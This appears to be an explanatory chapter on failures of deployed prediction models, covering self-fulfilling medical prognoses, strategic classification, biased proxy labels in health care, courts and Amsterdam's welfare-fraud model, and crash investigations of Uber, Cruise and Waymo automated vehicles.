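*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that using a medical prediction model can shorten patients' lives while the model's measured accuracy stays the same or improves.

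Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer, which can extend life but has side effects. Because of the side effects, a hospital that has been treating everyone decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients who would benefit while still giving it to patients who don't.

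The paper gives no figures for this case, so the following ones are invented, for 100 patients of each kind.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survive six months, slow-growing tumour | 60 | 60 |
| Survive six months, fast-growing tumour | 40 | 20 |
| Total survivors | 100 | 80 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

AUC is the ranking measure from the pneumonia study, with ties counting as half. Twenty more people die, and the AUC rises because they were all in the group predicted to do worse. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

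van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their result for a deliberately simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, the earlier policy treated everyone or no one, the new policy treats one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. In that setting, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on the old policy and the new one:

| Earlier policy | New policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
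|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat those with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat those with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The last row describes preventive medicine. If doctors give an effective drug to everyone whom a model places at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients will have one, and the model will look less accurate because doctors used its predictions to prevent heart attacks. A hospital that withdrew the model for that reason would be making a mistake.

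Checking calibration would have revealed the problem with radiotherapy. A model is *calibrated* if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, about 40% survive. After the policy change, only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which stays calibrated before and after deployment has been useless for treatment decisions, because outcomes have not changed. They add that researchers check calibration much less often than measures like AUC. If the hospital responds by retraining, the new model is calibrated again because it correctly predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, and the hospital goes on withholding treatment. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model stable.

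The proof shows that such harm is possible. No one knows how often it occurs in hospitals, but the conditions for it are ordinary. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical rule for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If doctors never offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, they won't find out when better machines have made it worthwhile for those patients.

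Sometimes the prediction doesn't change the outcome, as when a patient who dies without treatment would have died with it too. In the records, such a death looks the same as one that treatment would have prevented. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls predictions of this kind "operative" and argues that they belong to the same problem, because they too prevent doctors from learning.

### People who know that a model is reading

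Tumours don't react to a hospital's model, but loan applicants do react to a bank's. *Strategic classification* is the study of models whose subjects change their inputs to get a better result. In the usual set-up, the bank publishes or leaks its rule first, and each applicant with true features x then presents the features x′ that maximise

benefit of x′ under the rule − cost of changing x to x′

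Suppose a bank's risk score rises by θ for every open credit line, and changing the number of lines from x to x′ takes an applicant (x′ − x)² / 2m in effort, where a larger m means that change is easier. The applicant's best response is x′ = x − mθ. If θ is 2 and m is 0.5, every applicant closes one credit line and lowers their score by 2 points, although nobody has become more likely to repay. If everyone does this, the bank can move its cut-off by 2 points and approve the same people as before. But if only applicants who have read the right advice do it, they move ahead of equally reliable applicants who haven't, and the bank can't correct this by changing the cut-off.

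Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction, in which the bank's best strategy is the performative optimum. They simulated it with 18,357 real credit records, using a formula like the one above to generate applicants' changes to three of ten features, including the number of open credit lines. Retraining converged in a few rounds when the features were hard to change, but did not converge when they were easy to change. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the main difference between the two approaches is that strategic models start from what people want, while performative prediction only assumes that the data shift smoothly.

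An applicant who pays off a debt to improve a score may really become a safer borrower, and then the outcome changes along with the input. A bank that sees only the new score can't tell this applicant from one who raised the score without becoming safer.

Inputs can also come from people with no interest in being classified correctly. An online shop that ranks products by reviews assumes the reviews are honest opinions from a representative set of customers. Sellers can post fake ones, as Kästner notes in *Gathering Requirements*. The shop can accept reviews only from people who bought the product, or give more weight to reviewers with a good reputation. Each measure replaces the assumption with a weaker one. Even honest reviews can mislead through a feedback loop, in which products that rank highly early on sell more, collect more reviews and stay near the top.

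The wearers of the fall-detecting watch also damage the data, though they aren't trying to cheat anyone. Suppose 100 wearers each set off one false alarm a week while gardening, and 60 of them start leaving the watch indoors. Recorded false alarms drop from 100 a week to 40 with no change to the model, and developers who track that number see an improvement. If one of the 60 falls while gardening, the watch records nothing, so the fall doesn't count as a miss. The man who presses "I'm fine" from the floor wrongly adds one to the count of false alarms and removes one from the count of real falls. Theorists have begun to include such reactions, and a review also called *Performative Prediction* (2023) cites a model in which users lose trust in a system when its predictions are inaccurate.

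### Testing for an effect

A bank's ordinary records can't show whether its forecasts cause defaults, because borrowers with a high forecast risk were probably riskier to begin with. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose an experiment that assigns different predictions to similar groups and compares their outcomes. If the outcomes differ by more than chance allows, the predictions changed them. The experiment tests for *outcome performativity*, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines as the effect of specific decisions on individuals' outcomes, as distinct from a shift in the whole population.

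The bank could forecast a 10% default rate for one random group of loans and 20% for another. Under the formula 10 + 0.5θ, 15% of the first group and 20% of the second would default. With about 900 loans in each group, the bank would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the effect were a tenth as strong, it would need around 80,000 in each. Gower-Winter and Krempl derive general limits of this kind and identify "regions of indistinguishability", where too few interventions are available to tell whether predictions affect outcomes. They name palliative care among the fields where predictions may influence outcomes. An experiment there could mean giving doctors a false prognosis for a dying patient.

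When a person decides how to act on an algorithm's predictions, the design of a trial can affect how readily that person follows them, which changes the algorithm's estimated benefit. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) examines this by using data on judges from an earlier experiment to simulate other ways of running it. Even a randomised trial may therefore give the wrong estimate for a court that later uses the same tool under different conditions.

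These papers from 2025 and 2026 provide methods and simulations, but there are still few measurements from live systems. Measuring a full loop is even harder than measuring one round, because each group in the trial would need its own records and its own model, retrained on those records for months. A police force would have to divide a city into separate areas and accept that, if the urn model is right, patrols in some of them would get steadily worse until the trial ended.

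## 2018 to 2026: Sensor readings turned into driving decisions

A feedback loop may take months or years to distort a set of records. In an automated vehicle, a wrong assumption about what a sensor reading means can injure someone within seconds, because the software acts on its predictions before anyone looks at them. These vehicles record most of what they measure and compute, so investigators can often find the exact step where a decision went wrong.

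### From a reflection to the brakes

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also explains how the software turned sensor readings into driving decisions.

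The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own driving system. A lidar on the roof measured distances with laser pulses, eight radars did the same with radio waves, and eleven cameras filmed the surroundings. The software combined their readings into a list of objects and kept it updated. It then took the steps in this table, each of which relied on an assumption.

| Step | What Uber's software did | What had to be true |
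|---|---|---|
| Readings → object | Detected an object and tracked its position | Anything the car could hit shows up on the sensors |
| Object → class | Labelled it a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" | The object fits one of these classes, and the software can settle on the right one |
| Class → goal | Gave it a goal typical of its class, such as following its lane | Things in the same class behave alike |
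| Goal and past positions → path | Predicted where it would go, ignoring earlier positions if its class had changed | A new class means a new object |
| Path → plan | Changed speed or direction if the predicted path met the car's | The object will follow the predicted path |
| Plan → brakes | Waited one second before any very hard braking | The emergency may be a false alarm, and if it is real, the person in the driver's seat will act |

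The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", which it treated as stationary, or to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict that these pedestrians would cross if it had tracked them as pedestrians for long enough to measure their movement.

### Tempe, second by second

The woman was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph.

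| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | The car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Stationary or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
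| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Emergency; the one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed by a few miles per hour only because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction.

The sensors had picked her up when she was about 350 feet away, and they kept detecting her until the end. The prediction went wrong because the software needs at least two positions to work out a velocity:

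velocity = (latest position − earlier position) / time between them

Whenever the object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions, so it could not calculate a velocity and predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the class then lasted for another reading, the software had a short history again, but it combined this with the goal it assumed for that class, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was usually to travel along it. The predictions therefore alternated between an object standing still in the next lane and one moving along that lane, and neither would have collided with the car.

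The loss of the pedestrian's past positions was as important as the design's failure to allow for jaywalkers, which the NTSB noted and short accounts often blame. With one continuous track, the software would have had several seconds of evidence that she was moving sideways, even if it could not identify her as a pedestrian.

Removing the one-second wait, which has also drawn a lot of attention, would have helped only a little on its own, according to a rough calculation. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by only 5 m/s² each second. With those limits, a car doing 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. If it had started at 1.2 seconds, when the wait began, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, or at about 17 mph without the limit on the build-up. If the software had predicted her path correctly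 at 2.5 seconds, instead of predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane, the car would have had just enough time to stop.

Uber had added the wait because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. That fear was reasonable because when real emergencies are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is good, as with the watch's fall alerts. The NTSB accepts that a short delay may make sense technically, but objects that the system would not brake hard to make a crash less severe if it could not prevent the crash.

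### The person behind the wheel

Uber's argument that the one-second delay was safe depended on the operator, a trained employee who was supposed to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake. Van Lamsweerde would call this assumption an expectation of a person, which can fail even when the equipment works. A television show was streaming on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The software didn't warn her when the delay began.

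The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. In a later test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB also faulted Uber, whose procedures had made inattention more likely and harder to detect. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It recorded its operators on camera but rarely checked the footage, although it had already caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. People who watch a machine that almost always works tend to stop watching closely, an effect known as automation complacency.

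The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's own actions. She crossed in front of an approaching car at night, where there was no crosswalk, and her blood contained a level of methamphetamine that strongly indicates impairment. But a pedestrian in the road was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing between junctions. The company used motorised dummies to train operators for jaywalkers, but it had not designed the software to account for them.

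After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it kept an object's past positions when the object's class changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross at any point on the road. Uber also removed the wait before braking, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and put a second person back in each car. It kept Volvo's own emergency braking on during automated driving. Uber had previously disabled that system because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

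Volvo simulated the crash on the assumption that its sensors worked perfectly. Its standard system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Both companies had an interest in the result and already knew the details of the crash they were simulating. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

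### A list of what exists on the road

The four classes in Uber's software were themselves an assumption about what a car can meet. A typical classifier divides its confidence among the classes on its list:

P(vehicle) + P(pedestrian) + P(bicycle) + P(other) = 1

The classifier's probabilities add up to 1 whatever is in front of the car. A woman walking beside a bicycle has features of two classes, and bags hanging from the handlebars or an unusual viewing angle could change which class gets the higher probability from one reading to the next. The "other" class is meant to cover everything the remaining classes leave out, but Uber's design also assumed that an unknown object stays still.

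Driving software can classify an object correctly and still mispredict its movement, because the class implies how the object moves. In April 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles because it could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles such as bendy buses and lorries with trailers, according to the recall record *Ads software error may cause crash* (2023). If software correctly classifies a bendy bus as a vehicle but treats it as one rigid body, it may predict the wrong position for the rear half.

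Developers can add classes, but there will always be something they haven't listed. Another approach is to brake for any occupied space without identifying what is in it, though this means braking more often for things like plastic bags. Cruise used this approach as a fallback, and six months after the recall it caused one of the company's cars to brake for a woman whom the software had stopped tracking.

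### A frontal impact classed as a side impact

On 2 October 2023 an empty driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) pieces together a timeline from their reports. The reports are detailed but not fully independent. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar who studies automated driving, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors.

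The woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver was heading towards her in that lane. Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit her, its software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision. But the software did not account for collisions between other road users, so the car took no precautions.

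The Nissan struck the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did and threw her towards it. The Cruise software then stopped tracking her steadily. She entered the car's lane 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. According to Exponent's analysis, braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the car sent its braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) quotes Exponent's conclusion that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. That conclusion is more accurate for the seconds before the Nissan hit her than for the seconds after.

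The front bumper hit the pedestrian first, but she was so close that the car's own body partly hid her from its lidar, and the software recorded a side collision. The car chose between stopping and pulling over partly by where the impact had occurred, and this mistake led it to pull out of traffic, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise's filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that, because of a location error, the software failed to register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

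The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for 100 feet, but her body made a wheel spin. The software detected the slip and stopped the car without recognizing that a person was the cause. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified them.

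Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible, since a stationary car in traffic can cause another crash, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. In that respect the crash resembles the one at Warsaw, where the A320's software also worked as designed but relied on a misleading signal about contact.

Cruise staff called the idea that the car should have tracked a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Any particular sequence of this kind is rare, but Koopman answers that accidents caused by others are bound to happen near robotaxis, so the cars have to respond reasonably to most of them. Even without tracking her perfectly, the software had enough warning to make a cautious choice, because a person had been standing in the road, a car had hit her, and she had vanished. Koopman argues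 that the car should not have moved again without a remote operator's permission. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

In November Cruise recalled the collision software in its 950 driverless systems and said its update would have kept the car stationary. It had installed the update only in its supervised test fleet, and planned to add it to the driverless cars before they returned to service. According to Cruise, the California Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash.

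### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, filed three recalls between December 2025 and July 2026, each concerning a different part of how its cars turn sensor readings into driving actions. Recalls of this kind usually involve new software or new operating limits, and the cars do not have to go to a garage. The filings are NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on school buses, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on floods and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on freeways. Waymo wrote the descriptions in these filings and gave few technical details.

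| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Assumption that failed | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove past while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out | A car that seems to be in a bus's way should move | Staying put for the bus now takes priority |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in | Slowing is a safe enough response on a faster road | Cars avoid places and times with a high flood risk until Waymo has a final remedy |
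| Freeway construction | 3,871 | Drove at speed into closed lanes | The software recognises a construction zone and gives it enough weight against other hazards | Better recognition, a higher priority for the zones, and lower speed when the car may be in one |

The rule about not blocking buses caused no trouble of this kind until August 2025, when Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software more often classified the car as impeding a bus. Nobody had changed the rule, but it had depended on the old predictions, and testing the new prediction method by itself could easily have missed the problem.

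Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour and reported no collisions. The Austin school district, using cameras on its buses, counted at least 19 illegal passings from August to early December, according to Good Morning America. Waymo had updated its whole fleet by 17 November, but more incidents occurred in Austin in January 2026, including one with a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB is investigating and has not determined the cause, so it is unclear whether the original fault remained after the update or a different assumption failed.

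In the flood case, on 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water and continued more slowly. The detection worked, but the decision rule was wrong. The interim remedy leaves that rule unchanged and keeps cars away from such roads in risky weather. This changes the operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to work.

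The freeway failures show that correcting one set of cases may leave others unfixed. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. Under the new software, a car slows down as soon as it detects that it may be in a construction zone, without waiting for a confident classification.

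Cars that rely on cameras depend on a different assumption, that the image is clear enough to show what is on the road. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that uses cameras without lidar and requires a driver to supervise it. The agency had reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Human drivers also see poorly in these conditions, but they usually know it. A camera-based system has to detect from the image itself that visibility is poor, then slow down or alert the driver early enough.

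### A good average with a bad spot

These failures have to be weighed against how people drive. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer claimed that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the equivalent figure of about 92% fewer, and also includes Waymo's figures of 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

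In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities. They compared the rate of each type of crash per mile with human rates on surface streets in the same areas, adjusting for unreported crashes. They too found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. The gap is large enough that errors in the human benchmark are unlikely to explain all of it. But the researchers work for Waymo, and the study leaves out freeways, where the construction-zone failures happened. It also covers too few miles to compare deaths. American traffic kills somewhat more than one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over the distance studied.

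A low average can hide a high rate in a rare situation, because the average is a weighted sum:

overall crash rate = sum over situations of (share of miles in the situation) × (crash rate in it)

Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles everywhere, and driverless cars have 0.8 except near stopped school buses, where they have 40. If one mile in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus, the driverless cars' overall rate is 0.9999 × 0.8 + 0.0001 × 40 = 0.804. That is still about 80% lower than the human rate, even though a child getting off a bus is in ten times as much danger. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's cars have hit nobody in this way. But illegal passings without a collision don't add to a crash rate, so a company that looked only at crashes would not have found them.

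Human mistakes are also more varied. If one driver misunderstands the rule about school buses, the next driver probably doesn't, but every car with the August 2025 release had the same fault. Shared software also let Waymo correct all 3,067 vehicles within two weeks of starting the update. Finding the fault took much longer. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo identified the cause in October, after its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often.

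## 2019 to 2025: Labels that measure something else

Waymo's engineers could tell from recordings whether a car had driven past a stopped school bus. Many models predict things that nobody records so directly, such as how ill a person is, whether a benefit claim is correct or whether someone will commit another crime. Their developers have to use a proxy as the label. Training makes the predictions match that label, so where the label differs from what the developers want to predict, an accurate model's predictions differ in the same way. As with the watch's mislabelled falls, a test on held-out records can't reveal the difference.

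### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product, whose scores affected millions of patients.

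The software computed a risk score from a patient's past insurance claims. It did not use race. Its label was the cost of the patient's care in the following year, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more to treat. The hospital in the study automatically referred patients with the top 3% of scores to the programme, and asked doctors to consider others who scored above the 55th percentile.

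The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The records included diagnoses and test results as well as bills, so the researchers could compare patients' scores with how ill they were. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more signs of uncontrolled illness, such as higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

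The software predicted its label, the cost of care, well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because of unequal access to care. A hospital that compared predicted costs with actual costs, even separately for each group, would have found almost nothing wrong.

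To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for illness, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count probably understates their illness, and the true gap is larger. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings, which depend less on past diagnoses, also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

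The researchers then trained new models on the same records, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients in its own national data and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined predicted cost with predicted health cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This problem was easier to fix than most in this field because the hospitals already had a better label in their records.

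### Noise and bias in a label

Write y for the true quantity and ỹ for the label that somebody recorded:

ỹ = y + b(g) + e

Here g is the group a person belongs to or the circumstances of the recording, b(g) is the average error in those circumstances, and e is random error that averages zero for every kind of case. A model that minimises squared error on plenty of data predicts the average label for cases with inputs x:

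average of ỹ given x = (average of y given x) + (average of b(g) given x)

The random error has dropped out, but the systematic error b(g) remains.

Suppose a hospital has one place to give, either to a patient of kind A, who needs $5,000 of care a year, or to a patient of kind B, who needs $4,000.

| Thousands of dollars | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| True need | 5 | 4 |
| One patient's recorded cost, with a random error of 3 either way | 2 or 8 | 1 or 7 |
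| Average of 400 such patients | About 5 | About 4 |
| Average if the system spends 2 less on every patient of kind A | 3 | 4 |

With random error alone, comparing one A patient with one B patient gives the wrong order a quarter of the time. Averaging over 400 patients of each kind shrinks the error in each average to about 0.15, and the model ranks A above B. With the systematic error, the model ranks B first, and a larger dataset makes that wrong order more likely. Leaving the group out of the model's inputs may not help. In the health-cost study, the software's inputs did not include race, but past claims already reflected the lower spending.

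Random errors in yes-or-no labels distort probabilities as well as adding noise. If clerks flip 10% of labels at random, a kind of case that is truly positive 5% of the time appears positive 14% of the time (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9). The order of cases from least to most likely stays the same, but a perfect model would score only 90% accuracy on a test whose labels contain the same errors.

### Construct validity

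Psychologists and education researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe, such as intelligence or the quality of a teacher. They call such a thing a *construct*. A measure is *reliable* if repeating the measurement gives much the same result, and it has *construct validity* if it captures the construct it is meant to. Health-care cost is very reliable, since anyone who adds up the same bills gets the same total, but in the American programmes it was not a valid measure of need.

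*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this vocabulary to computer science. It divides construct validity into seven parts, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) summarises, mostly as questions. The table applies them to re-arrest, the label that risk tools in American courts commonly use in place of reoffending.

| Part | Question | Re-arrest as a measure of reoffending |
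|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, because offending often leads to arrest |
| Content validity | Does it cover all the relevant parts of the construct? | No, because many offences never lead to an arrest |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Researchers can compare it with surveys of victims, but only for whole populations |
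| Discriminant validity | What else does it capture? | Where the police patrol, and how hard they work on a case |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes? | It predicts convictions, but these usually follow from arrests, so the test is weak |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what is already known? | Partly: re-arrest falls with age, as criminologists expect of offending |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Courts may hold people longer because they live where arrests are common |

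A measure can pass some of these tests and fail others, so validity is a matter of degree and depends on what the measure is used for. Re-arrest, for example, would be a suitable label for a police force that wants to predict how many cells it will need.

If nobody were ever arrested without having offended, the label would have a simple structure:

P(re-arrest) = P(reoffence) × P(arrest, given a reoffence)

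Suppose 30% of people in each of two towns reoffend once, and police make arrests for half of the offences in the first town and a fifth in the second. The recorded reoffending rates are 15% and 6%, and a model with any input that indicates the town will rate people in the first town as two and a half times as risky as people in the second. The label also misses occasional offenders far more often than persistent ones. If each offence has a one in five chance of leading to an arrest, someone who commits five offences has a 67% chance of being arrested at least once.

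Some developers of risk tools restrict the label to arrests for violence because they believe police pursue violent crime more evenly than drug use. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) tested that belief on police records of violent incidents from 16 states. The chance of arrest varied substantially with the type of offence and the place. For assault and robbery, it was generally higher when the offender was white. One possible explanation discussed in the paper is that police put fewer resources into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black. When the researchers tried to explain the racial difference by the characteristics of the crimes, its size and even its direction depended on which crimes they included.

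In Oakland's drug records the error probably ran the other way, against non-white residents, so no single correction for race will fix arrest data. The 2021 paper's clearest practical warning is that a tool trained on arrests can severely underestimate the risk that sex offenders will reoffend, because so few of their crimes lead to an arrest. The paper's own data contain only incidents known to the police, so unreported crimes are missing from them too.

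The same questions now apply to labels produced by software. Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's output, and treat the grade as a substitute for human judgement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to ask whether such grades should be used this way. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) observes that construct validity still receives limited attention in AI evaluation, and proposes a model of how measurement failures compound in multi-stage automated evaluations.

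### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew most of these dangers when it began to design a welfare-fraud model in 2019. The project is unusually well documented because officials gave reporters several versions of the model and ran the reporters' tests on the city's own records. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes the project. Most of the figures here come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

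When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and have a larger share of them uncover a real problem. Catching errors early would also help applicants, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), keeping vulnerable people out of debt mattered more to the city than catching as many fraudsters as possible. In one document, the city projected that its model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

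Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first review of applications. It used the same kind of readable model that had revealed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, with 15 inputs such as assets, previous benefits and the number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, states that one employee then checked whether the application deserved an investigation, another investigated it and a third made the decision.

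The training data were 3,400 past investigations, each labelled "investigation-worthy" or not. The labels came from city employees' findings, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The label therefore recorded what an investigator had concluded, not necessarily whether the application was correct. The sample was also unrepresentative, because more than 50% of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

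### Testing for bias with the same kind of label

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

| | Dutch nationals | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
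| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who were not investigation-worthy | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had chosen the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, people without Dutch nationality fared about 30% worse than Dutch nationals. People with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Dutch nationals fared worse on the measure in the last row. If two groups really differ in how often their applications are faulty, an imperfect model generally can't equalise all of these measures at once.

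Every row but the first depends on the definition of "wrongly", which here means that an investigator found no reason for an investigation. The figures imply that investigators judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. If, in five of every 100 non-Dutch applications, investigators objected to something they would have let pass in a Dutch one, and the model flagged all five, the table would count those five as correct. The real share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged would then be 22.7%, not 17.7%. If investigators were instead more lenient with non-Dutch applicants, the table would exaggerate the model's bias. A test based on investigators' verdicts cannot show whether the investigators were biased in either direction.

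The city corrected the model by reweighting its training records. A common formula for such weights, for group g and label y, is

w(g, y) = P(g) · P(y) / P(g, y)

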